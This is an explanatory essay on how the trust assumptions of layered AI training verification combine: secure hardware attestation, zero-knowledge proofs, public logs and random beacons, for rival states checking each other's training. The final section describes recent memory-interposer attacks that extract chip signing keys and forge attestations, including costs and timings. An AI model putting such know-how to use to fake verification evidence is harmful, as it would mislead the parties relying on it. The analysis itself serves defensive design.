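# The combined trust assumptions of a layered AI verification stack

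## The four layers and the claim they support

A layered AI verification stack combines technical tools to help the owner of a data centre support a claim about its AI training to someone who does not trust the owner, such as the claim that a training run used only the data the owner declared. Four tools can serve as layers: secure hardware that signs records of what it runs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation is correct, public logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and public random values that decide which records get a closer look. Each relies on trust assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a check to be reliable but that the check itself does not establish. For example, a chip's signature is good evidence only if nobody has copied the signing key, and the signature looks the same whether or not someone has. If a stack needs all of its layers, the result depends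 on all of their assumptions.

### Why rivals would check each other's training

The demand for such tools comes from a coordination problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want somebody to confirm that they are all slowing down together. States face the same problem. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, observes that states often refuse to bind themselves unless their counterparts are bound too, and that an agreement will change little if nobody can detect violations. It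 cites the Cold War as a precedent, when new methods of verifying missiles widened the range of possible deals and eventually helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's (2026) account of their September summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither arrangement lets one country check what the other trains. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries, but add that the available mechanisms differ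 in maturity.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests some things one side might want to check, including that a set of chips only runs finished models and trains none, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in what gets checked.) The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing power, the origin of the training data and compliance with safety tests.

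No serious developer would agree to settle any of these claims by simply handing everything over for inspection. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has the model, and the code and data contain much of what a competitor would need to build another. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. Spying does not remove the tradeoff, because the party under scrutiny still has to cooperate. Satellites can show buildings and power lines, and a cyber operation may reveal a good deal, but Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods can give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

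The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence. The verifier examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim. Two states that sign the same agreement may each play both roles.

In almost any realistic case the prover also owns the machines. It keeps the chips on its own territory, under guard, and would not move its most valuable models to a rival's building for verification. Computer security usually protects a machine's owner from outside attackers, but here the owner is the possible cheat and can open the case, probe the circuits and take as long as it likes. Cloud companies already sell hardware that produces signed evidence about its software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between that equipment and anything able to withstand a state with physical access. Experts disagree widely about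 how hard the gap is to close. For verification features inside AI hardware, the UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Every layer uses the same few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which takes data of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a word or a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a file, and two files with matching hashes can be treated as identical.

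A commitment uses this to fix data without revealing it. The simplest way to make one is to attach a long random number to the data and publish the hash of the two together. Without the random number, a verifier who suspected the prover of using a particular file could hash that file and compare. The prover can later open the commitment by revealing the data and the number, so that anyone can check that the data hasn't changed. When the data is secret, it is more useful for the prover to keep the commitment closed and prove something about the data.

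A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key, which is required to produce a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key, which is all anyone needs to check it. If the message is altered in any way, the check fails.

### What each layer contributes

The first layer is secure hardware, centered on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The TEE runs a program on its data and outputs the results with an attestation, a statement signed with a hardware-held key that identifies the software the device is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs that hash together with any output that needs to be attested. The verifier then compares the hash with that of a program it has reviewed. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*,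 distinguish two services that a TEE can provide: integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the computation, and confidentiality, meaning that outsiders cannot read it. The verifier cares about integrity and the prover about confidentiality. Only this layer has contact with the physical machine, so only it can tie a record to an event on a particular chip.

The second layer consists of succinct arguments, which are short cryptographic proofs that a long computation was done correctly. Checking one takes much less work than redoing the computation. The prover starts with a precisely specified computation and all of its data, some of it secret, and produces a proof that the verifier can check in milliseconds to seconds, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. To do this, the prover first rewrites the computation as a large set of equations. A matrix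 multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, becomes many small multiply-and-add equations. The prover then convinces the verifier that it knows values for every intermediate quantity that satisfy all the equations. A succinct proof does not automatically keep the data secret. One that reveals nothing about the private values is called a zero-knowledge proof, and Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency world often use that name for proofs that are merely succinct. Rival states would need proofs that are both succinct and zero-knowledge. This layer shows that the arithmetic is right without relying on a chip maker's word, but it does not show where or when the computation was done.

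An append-only log is a public record built from hashes so that past entries cannot be changed without detection. It takes in records, usually as hashes, and produces a single short value that summarises them all. The usual construction is a Merkle tree, in which the log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. A short list of hashes along the path from an entry to the root is enough to show that the entry is in the tree. The log shows which records exist and when the list closed, but not whether the records are true, and a false entry stays in public view permanently. Allen and colleagues note a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web, where a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a certain site but not that the report is accurate.

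The last layer is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random values nobody should be able to predict or steer. It takes no input from the prover or the verifier and gives both the same number at a scheduled time. That number determines which records to examine. A dishonest prover would choose genuine records, while a verifier might choose the ones it was most curious about, and outsiders could not tell whether the verifier's choice was fair or arranged.

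Choosing matters because proofs are slow to generate. Xia and colleagues report that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so proving an entire large training run would be impractical.

### One claim, traced in six steps

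Suppose a state has trained a model in its own data centre and has given a rival commitments to the code and data it would use. The training run is logged as 10,000 segments, each an unbroken stretch of updates to the weights. The state claims that every logged segment is a run of the declared code on the declared data, and that each segment starts from the model state with which the previous one ended. The claim does not cover whether the declared code and data obey a treaty, which Harack and colleagues would settle inside a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure. It also does not cover training that was never logged.

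Checking a training run in pieces is an established idea. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer keeps intermediate states and a list of the data behind each update so that a verifier can replay selected updates. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure closer to the present example. It loads one block of training into a TEE, confirms that the weights and other stored values match hashes recorded earlier, reruns the block, and fails it if the new output differs from the old by more than a set tolerance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has a related aim for published research, which is to let the public check which data went into a model while the training method stays private. Its tests cover models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The example here uses succinct arguments instead of rerunning the block.

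1. The chips train the model inside TEEs, alongside a small recording program that both sides have reviewed. At the end of each segment this program hashes the starting state, the code, the data and the final state, together with a random number that keeps the contents hidden, and the chip signs the result. The prover ends up with 10,000 signed hashes. Without their signatures they fill about 320 kilobytes, for a run whose data may fill many terabytes.

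2. The prover sends the hashes to the log, which adds each one as an entry. In a tree of 10,000 entries, at most 14 further hashes connect any single entry to the root.

3. The log's operator closes the list by signing the root and the number of entries. Log witnesses, independent parties that co-sign a log's state so that different readers cannot receive different logs, sign the same values. The prover can no longer replace a segment's record without changing a root that others have already signed.

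4. At a time fixed in advance, and after the log has closed, the beacon publishes a value. A public rule turns that value into 300 different numbers between 1 and 10,000. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same 300 segments.

5. For each selected segment the prover produces a succinct argument, in zero-knowledge form. It shows that the prover knows a starting state, code and data that match the logged hash and the earlier declarations, and that running the code on them gives the final state in the same record. A similar argument shows that the starting state equals the previous segment's final state.

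6. The verifier checks the chips' attestations, the signatures on the log, the path from each selected entry to the root, the beacon value and the choice of segments that follows from it, and finally the proofs. If anything fails, it rejects the claim. If everything passes, it accepts, without having seen the weights, the code or the data.

The fifth step is the furthest from current practice. If Xia and colleagues' factor of a thousand held for full training, proving 300 of 10,000 segments would take 30 times as much computing as the whole original run. Proving 300 of a million shorter segments would take 0.3 times as much, and faster provers would also help. The example is useful for tracing what the verifier relies on, however much computing the proofs end up needing.

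For 9,700 of the segments, the verifier has only a signed hash and the knowledge that the prover should not have been able to predict which segments the beacon would select. For the other 300, it has proofs about hashes that came from chips in the prover's building. Whether "accept" means that the claim is true therefore depends on many assumptions.

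## How the assumptions of several layers combine

The assumptions behind an accepted claim can fail in different ways. A mathematical proof might refute one, while another might fail because someone probes the hardware to steal a secret or accepts a bribe. Sorting the assumptions by kind makes it harder to overlook any and shows what sort of evidence could support each.

### Eight kinds of assumption

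Every layer uses hashes and therefore depends on mathematical hardness, the assumption that no practical method exists for solving certain problems, such as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme requires solving the underlying problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard. Judson and Feigenbaum explain in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) that researchers lack the mathematical tools to rule out an efficient method. They add that a sound assumption can still fail if somebody chooses a standard's constants in bad faith. Researchers widely believe that the US National Security Agency did this to put a back door in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

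The random oracle model is an idealisation that makes security proofs possible by treating a hash function as if it gave a random output for each new input. Many succinct arguments need this model because they use the Fiat-Shamir transform, in which the prover hashes its own messages and uses the result in place of a random challenge from the verifier. Real hash functions are fixed public programs, and researchers have long known of protocols for which the transform is secure in the model but insecure in reality. Those protocols were contrived, but *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents attacks that it describes as practical. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the new cases "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and predicts that no real-world break will follow. This is less reassuring here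 than it is for ordinary users, because the prover is a state that writes the code its proofs are about and has the resources to look for contrived cases.

Some proof systems also rest on mathematical conjectures that may yet be proved or refuted. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), nearly all hash-based succinct arguments in production rely on such conjectures about Reed-Solomon codes, which are lists of values produced by simple polynomials. These systems aim for 128 bits of security, meaning that a cheat would need about 2^128 steps, but they fully reach that level only if the conjectures are true. One conjecture is roughly that if random mixtures of two lists are usually close to a valid list, then the two lists are close to valid ones. Kambiré (2026) proved in *Proximity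 Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* that this is false for a certain family of codes when "close" allows nearly as many errors as the code could ever tolerate.

The failure of a conjecture can weaken a system's security without eliminating it. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote after earlier refutations that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might offer only 80. Losing 20 bits makes cheating about a million times easier, though it may still be infeasible. Designers can restore the lost bits with more cautious settings, but this usually makes proofs larger.

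Other assumptions are about people. A threshold assumption requires at least a certain number of a group's members to be honest, and that number depends on the design. Xia and colleagues note that one honest provider is enough if several providers run the same computation and a referee settles their disputes. *OVIG*, which checks outsourced training by replaying parts of it, needs an honest majority on its committee. It also assumes that everyone is economically rational, because it relies on the threat of losing a deposit to deter providers from cheating. A company might well behave that way, but a state could value a secret military advantage more than any deposit.

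Physical protection is the assumption that nobody has opened the chip and read its signing key, or altered what the chip does. People often treat it as part of a general trust in the hardware, which includes other assumptions. Xia and colleagues observe that a TEE requires trust in its vendor and in how the vendor built it. Either kind of trust can be misplaced without anyone touching the chip, because a dishonest vendor could secretly keep copies of the keys and the chip's internal code could contain a software fault.

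Correct software deserves its own entry because a theorem about a design doesn't guarantee that the program a laboratory installs implements that design correctly. Judson and Feigenbaum mention blockchain applications that became open to attack because their programmers had used the Fiat-Shamir method incorrectly. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a framework for auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs, treats its proof software as trusted code and relies on standard signing practices to establish where that code came from.

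Timing matters most for the beacon. If the prover learns the random value before the log closes, it can run the 300 selected segments honestly and run anything it likes in the other 9,700, and every signature and proof would still pass.

The last kind of assumption is that the statement proved matches the rule agreed. A proof establishes exactly what its equations express, but the rule is written in words, so the two can differ. OVIG compares the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) from the provider's run with those from a replay, and rejects differences above a set boundary. It is not designed to catch deviations too small to cross the boundary, or attacks on the optimizer state (the extra numbers that training keeps alongside the weights). A treaty that said "train only as declared" would therefore forbid more than this check can detect. Judson and Feigenbaum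 use the term "modelling assumptions" for assumptions that nobody can judge apart from their social or physical setting. A cryptographer can't settle this one alone, because it depends on what the parties meant to prohibit.

### From a list to a formula

A list of assumptions does not show which failures would matter. For that the verifier needs to know how they combine, and a small case is enough to show the method. Take a single segment, and suppose the claim is only that its final state is what the declared code produces from the declared data and starting state. A chip's attestation can support this claim, and so can a succinct argument. Three assumptions are involved:

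- H: nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.
- K: the chip's signing key is secret and its protected area works.
- P: the proof system rejects false statements.

The attestation relies on H and K. The succinct argument relies on H and P, because it refers to the data through a hash.

If each layer covers a part of the claim that the other doesn't, the claim needs both layers, and soundness requires the union of their assumptions. The union of {H, K} and {H, P} is {H, K, P}, with H counted once. As a formula:

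sound if H and K and P

In the small case, however, both layers check the same thing. The verifier insists that both pass, so a false claim gets through only if both are wrong about it. This is easy to get backwards: the verifier requires the attestation *and* the proof, but it is safe if the assumptions of the attestation *or* those of the proof hold:

sound if (H and K) or (H and P)

which simplifies to

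sound if H and (K or P)

H stays outside the brackets because both layers rely on it. Suppose the prover can find two data sets with the same hash, one permitted and one forbidden. It declares the permitted one and trains on the forbidden one. The chip signs a record with the expected hash, and the succinct argument correctly shows that the prover knows some data with that hash, so both checks pass even though the claim is false.

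Safety engineers have analysed failures in this way for decades. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system. A fault tree starts from the failure that the engineers fear and works down to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. To get the tree from a soundness formula, one replaces every assumption by its failure and swaps "and" with "or":

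false claim can pass if H fails, or (K fails and P fails)

A cut set is a smallest set of assumptions whose joint failure lets a false claim through. "Smallest" means that taking any member out would leave a set that is harmless by itself, which matches the definition of a minimal cut set in *BFL* (2022), a paper on the logic of fault trees. With three assumptions it is easy to list all eight combinations of failures. Five of them let a false claim through: H alone, H with K, H with P, K with P, and all three together. Three of those five contain H plus something unnecessary, so they drop out. What remains is

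{H} and {K, P}

A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. With the second layer added, K and P are no longer single points of failure, but H still is. If the claim had needed both layers, the cut sets would have been {H}, {K} and {P}, and any single failure would have been enough to undermine the claim.

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 assumptions can combine in more than a million ways. Jahanian describes a standard shortcut called MOCUS, which starts with the failure being analyzed and replaces each gate with its inputs. Inputs to an AND gate stay on one row, while inputs to an OR gate go on separate rows. When only basic causes remain, each row is a candidate for a minimal set of causes, and the analyst removes any row that contains all the causes in another.

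The same scheme can represent threshold assumptions with what BFL calls a voting gate, which triggers when at least k of its N inputs fail. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three dishonest members can approve a false claim, so there are ten cut sets, one for each way to choose three members from five. If one honest member were enough to block a false claim, there would be a single cut set containing all five.

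Writing the formula can also show that an assumption matters less than a list suggests. OVIG lists six assumptions, including an honest committee majority and an honestly calibrated boundary. The committee also verifies the calibration. If that check works, a dishonest calibrator can succeed only with a dishonest majority, which can already approve whatever it likes, so the calibrator's honesty adds no cut set. If the committee can't reliably recognise a bad boundary, the calibrator becomes a single point of failure. The list should therefore also include the committee's ability to recognise a bad boundary.

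### The arithmetic of failure

Even when every assumption holds, a check may have a soundness error, which is a small stated probability of passing a false claim. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are not independent. Cryptographers use this rule, called the union bound, to combine soundness errors. In the running example, each of the 300 selected segments comes with two succinct arguments. If every argument has a soundness error of 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion, the chance that any of the 600 wrongly passes is at most 600 × 2^-40, or about one in 1.8 billion.

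The same sum applies to repeated attempts. A prover that could build and discard 2^40 candidate proofs in private would raise the bound to 1, making it useless. Designers therefore want much smaller errors for proofs that the prover creates without a live exchange with the verifier.

Suppose a claim depends on five assumptions and an analyst gives each a 2% chance of being false. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. If the assumptions are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If a single event would break all five and nothing else would break any of them, the chance is 2%.

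If the members of a cut set fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances. In the small case, K and P both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, though this figure is too low if one event could break both. Adding H's 2% brings the total chance of failure to 2.04%, compared with 5.9% if the claim had needed all three. Nearly all the risk comes from H, so a third way of checking the arithmetic would barely reduce it. Similarly, in Jahanian's worked example of a safety system with seven parts and seven cut sets, a single pair of valves accounts for about 95% of the chance that the system fails.

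Adding 2^-40 to 2% would mix two different kinds of number. The 2^-40 comes from a theorem. Given the theorem's assumptions, anyone who knows the mathematics can calculate what share of the possible random challenges would let a false statement pass. The 2% is a measure of somebody's confidence. Another expert might say 0.1% or 20%, and no calculation would show which of them was right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. When a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, it has really given the chance on condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the soundness of the argument. Then

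P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. They suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For verification, let X be the acceptance of a false claim and A the truth of all the assumptions. P(X | A) is 2^-40. Suppose P(not A) is 2%. P(X | not A) is much higher than in the disaster example, because a cheating prover looks for broken assumptions, whereas a mistake in a risk report does not make an asteroid impact more likely. If the prover finds and uses any assumption that fails, P(X | not A) is 1 and P(X) is 2%. Improving the proof system from 2^-40 to 2^-128 would change P(X) only in the thirteenth decimal place. If the prover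 might never learn of the failure, P(X) is lower, but still far larger than 2^-40.

The theorem applies only when its assumptions are true. Some proof systems begin with a setup ceremony that generates secret values, which the participants must then destroy. Anyone who keeps or reconstructs those values can forge proofs. If that happens, the 2^-40 bound no longer applies, even if the verifier still reports it.

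Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise an extremely low risk estimate than to lower it, because practically any other value is higher. Using published work on retractions, they suggest that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. An analyst could similarly base a judged figure on how many generations of secure chips researchers have broken, or how many conjectures they have refuted. Such counts are useful but rough, since a state may look harder than academics do and has no reason to publish what it finds. The main conclusion does not need a precise figure, because a judged chance of either 0.5% or 8% is far larger than the proved one.

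### Soundness, secrecy and the two parties

The formula so far covers soundness, the verifier's protection against false claims. The prover also cares about secrecy, which needs a separate formula. Suppose the prover must run each segment on secure chips from two unrelated vendors, and the verifier accepts only if both attest to the same result. To pass off a false result, the prover has to defeat both chips. A spy who wants the weights needs to defeat only one, because both hold a copy. With the second chip added, soundness requires only that one chip or the other be secure, but secrecy requires that both be secure.

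Requiring both systems to accept a claim also makes an honest claim more likely to fail, since a fault in either system is enough to block acceptance. The table assumes that each system has a 2% chance of each problem and that the two are independent.

| Problem | Party chiefly harmed | One system | Two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim passes | Verifier | 2% | 0.04% |
| Secret data leaks | Prover | 2% | 3.96% |
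| An honest claim fails | Prover | 2% | 3.96% |

Wrongful rejection is a practical concern for any check that replays training, because different processors round numbers differently, so honest runs do not match exactly. OVIG gives a formula for how individual errors build up in a random audit. If 10 of 10,000 honest segments would wrongly fail, an audit of 300 will include at least one of them about 26% of the time, and between rival states that would be a false accusation of cheating.

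A second layer does not have to compromise secrecy this much. A zero-knowledge proof that the prover generates on its own machines shows the data to no new party, although the proving software has to handle the data correctly. OVIG, by contrast, requires the provider to make evidence available for replay and offers no data privacy during disputes. That may suit a customer who pays a cloud company to train on the customer's own data, but a state would be giving its model to the people it most wants to keep it from.

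Even within one cryptographic tool, soundness and privacy can depend on different assumptions. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system that lets writers prove that a human composed a text without revealing how they typed it. Its threat table lists the writer as the adversary for soundness and the verifier as the adversary for the privacy of the typing data. The system uses Pedersen commitments, which hide their contents perfectly, so no future advance in mathematics or computing can expose them. Its soundness, however, depends on certain problems being hard to solve, so a mathematical breakthrough could allow forgeries without exposing what the commitments hide.

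The two parties also need their assumptions to hold for different lengths of time. The verifier mostly needs them to hold until it accepts a claim, since a forgery method discovered ten years later doesn't make the claim false. The prover needs its secrets to stay hidden for as long as they are worth stealing, and it can't take back a proof or commitment it has already published.

The same division arose long ago in nuclear arms control. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, starts from the need for the country that declares its nuclear material and the country that inspects it to trust the same measuring device. Tolk (2007), in slides for a disarmament study group, distinguishes authentication, which assures inspectors that the device works as specified and that nobody has tampered with the results, from certification,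 which the owner of the items carries out for its own assurance. In the design described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host country supplies the hardware that processes the secret measurements, and the inspector supplies the program it runs. This eases both sides' worries, but the inspector must still assume that the hardware runs the program faithfully, and the host must assume that the program does not leak secrets through its results.

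An AI verification stack needs a separate assumption tally, a written list of the assumptions and how they combine, for each property and each party. Parties can also differ in how confident they are in the same assumption. If the verifier's own country made the chips, the verifier may be quite sure that the vendor is honest, while the prover suspects a hidden channel for stealing its model weights.

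### What composition theorems guarantee

Taking the union of the layers' assumptions is safe only if joining the layers creates no new way to cheat. Cryptographers have found many protocols that are secure alone but insecure when several run together. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) offers the best-known remedy, which is to define a protocol's security by comparing it with an ideal version. For a log, the ideal version might be an incorruptible clerk who accepts entries, shows everybody the same list and never alters past entries. A real protocol meets this definition if any damage an attacker could do to it could also be done to the clerk's version.

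The precise definition uses an imaginary observer called the environment, which stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users and other protocols. The environment supplies inputs, receives outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout the run, then guesses whether the protocol was the real one or the ideal one. A proof of security must provide a simulator, which is an attacker on the ideal protocol that imitates the attack on the real one so well that no environment can tell the two apart with more than a negligible probability. Exchanging messages throughout the run makes this definition harder to satisfy than older ones, which let the environment act only before and after the run, but it also makes the composition theorem possible.

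The theorem lets designers analyse a system with ideal parts and then replace them with real ones. If a stack is sound with the clerk, it remains sound with any log protocol that achieves the clerk's ideal, whatever else is running at the same time. This holds even if an attacker coordinates its actions across all the parts, because any such attack can be translated into one on the idealised stack together with separate attacks on the individual parts. The finished stack still depends on the parts' assumptions, so if the log protocol needs honest witnesses and a good hash function, the stack does too. Under its conditions, the theorem guarantees that combining the parts adds no further assumptions.

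One condition is that different instances run independently. The 2018 revision of Canetti's paper sets aside components shared by several protocols for separate treatment. Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas point out in *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* that the basic theorem would give every protocol instance its own set of registered public keys, whereas in practice people use one key pair for many purposes. In *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (2006), Canetti, Dodis and colleagues found natural protocols that satisfy the strongest definitions then known and yet interact badly with a rogue protocol that uses the same setup. The paper extends the theory to cover shared components.

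Even that extension did not settle whether a designer may replace an idealised shared component with a real one. Badertscher and colleagues show that the replacement can invalidate a proof even when the real component is *more* secure. In one example, a protocol sorts transactions by size and sends them to a shared ledger. A designer can "prove" that it sorts them alphabetically, because the ideal ledger lets an attacker rearrange entries and the simulator can use this to produce whatever order it needs. If a better ledger forbids rearrangement, the simulator cannot do this, and the false claim can no longer be proved this way. The original proof relied on a weakness that a real ledger may not have. Badertscher and colleagues also give conditions under which a replacement is safe, for example that the simulator uses the ledger only in ways open to honest users.

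In an AI verification stack, each connection that no theorem covers needs its own assumption. Suppose the chips use one key to sign both training records and attestations for cloud customers. The verifier must then assume that no customer's program can obtain a signature on a message that looks like a training record. A distinct label at the start of each type of message would prevent this, but only if every program that uses the key applies the labels correctly.

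Another difficulty is that SHA-256, the standard hash function for logs, takes a lot of computation inside a succinct argument. Condrey estimates that it needs about 25,000 equations per hash, compared with about 250 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs. Condrey therefore uses SHA-256 outside the proof and Poseidon inside it. A stack that did the same would need both functions to resist collisions, and some way to show that the two hashes refer to the same data.

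Proofs about other proofs also depend on how their parts are connected. Designers of large systems split a computation into many pieces, prove each piece, and then produce one short proof that all the smaller proofs are valid. Kadianakis notes that each team connects the pieces in its own way, with "lots of glue in between", and sets the end of 2026 as the deadline for teams to supply a formal argument that their arrangement is sound.

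Sometimes a component's stated assumptions rule out the intended use. The auditing framework in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* assumes that the computer running its scripts does not tamper with its own programs. This is reasonable when a company cooperates with its auditor. But in a rival's data centre, the computer belongs to the prover, the party under suspicion, so a verifier who adopted the framework unchanged would again have to assume that the prover is honest.

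## Secure hardware and attestation

A secure chip should sign only true statements about what it runs, even though the prover owns the machine. The formula for the small case uses one letter, K, for everything this requires: a secret key and a working protected area. K combines multiple assumptions, and researchers have broken several of them since September 2025, in three cases with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

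### From the key in the chip to the verifier's decision

Most of the evidence concerns three products. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The machine's owner controls the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and the BIOS, which starts the computer. The protection is meant to hold even if the owner has tampered with both.

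A chip signs its attestations with a key that it derives from a secret stored inside it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the vendor knows either the key or the secret, and so can certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier must therefore assume that the vendor keeps these secrets secure and gives them to nobody. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain using TEEs, argues that a government could order a chip maker to hand over these secrets and forbid it to tell anyone. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative. Under a treaty, it would matter which government had that power. If the United States were the prover and its data centres used chips from an American company, a Chinese verifier would have to assume that the US government had not obtained the chips'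 signing keys.

When a virtual machine starts, the firmware, which is low-level software that the vendor supplies with the chip, sets up the memory protections and hashes the software the machine loads. This hash is the launch measurement. The verifier assumes that the firmware did both jobs correctly and that nobody changed the software after launch, because the measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start. The measurement may not cover everything loaded then. According to *Physical integrity*, a host can supply start-up tables containing code that the protected machine will run, and Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them.

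The verifier must also know which measurement to expect. If both sides review the recording program's source code, each must be able to compile it into exactly the same file, or the hash is of little use. Commercial clouds do not offer this for their own start-up software. *Physical integrity* reports that Google keeps the source of its version private, and that Microsoft publishes its source but gives outsiders no way to match it to the running program.

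When the recording program finishes a segment, it requests a signed report from the chip. The chip signs the launch measurement together with data that the program supplies, which in the running example is the segment's hash. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, points out that the firmware on AMD's chips signs this data without interpreting it. The signature therefore shows that the measured program supplied the hash, but whether the hash is correct depends on the program.

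This step also poses a risk to the prover. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If a logged hash used a weak random number, the verifier might be able to test guesses about what the prover trained on, though the weakness would not help a false claim pass.

Finally, the verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with the vendor's own, compares the measurement with the expected one, and looks up the firmware version and any revocations. The signature algorithm adds a hardness assumption that other layers share. Intel's best status for a machine is "UpToDate". Revocation works only if someone discovers a compromise. Sakurai notes that somebody must report it to the vendor, which may then take time to act, and a state that had quietly extracted a key would report nothing.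 The vendor must also keep the service running. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* says Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, but an arms agreement could easily last longer.

None of these checks shows where the chip is. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, and *Physical integrity* points out that anyone can run it on a TDX machine in a basement. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

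### What the recent attacks broke

Server processors encrypt main memory because it sits on separate modules that the machine's owner can reach. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can record the encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and can learn a secret from repeated patterns without breaking the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *Poster: TEE.fail*, call deterministic encryption a step back from the older version of SGX for personal computers, which avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while server chips needed to protect up to a terabyte.

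WireTap, an attack disclosed in September 2025, used an interposer against SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics. The researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity*, and used a forged attestation to join the test network of a blockchain called Secret, where they received the seed that protects its data.

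In October, TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues again spent under $1,000 on equipment, which earlier work had estimated would cost about $170,000. They took the key from a machine with UpToDate status. *Physical integrity* says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says it takes three.

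Both attacks read protected memory, which holds a key that the vendor has certified. A prover does the verifier no harm by reading its own training data, but whoever has the key can sign anything. TEE.fail demonstrates this with a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest level. A stolen key also works on any computer, so unless the verifier restricts which individual chips it accepts, it must assume that no chip of any accepted model has leaked its key anywhere in the world. The prover could buy a single server to extract one.

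In the running example, a stolen key would let the prover sign all 10,000 records without using the recording program. The succinct arguments would still expose any false record among the 300 selected segments. But if the prover falsified only one segment, that segment would go unselected 97% of the time, and the attestation is the only evidence for unselected segments.

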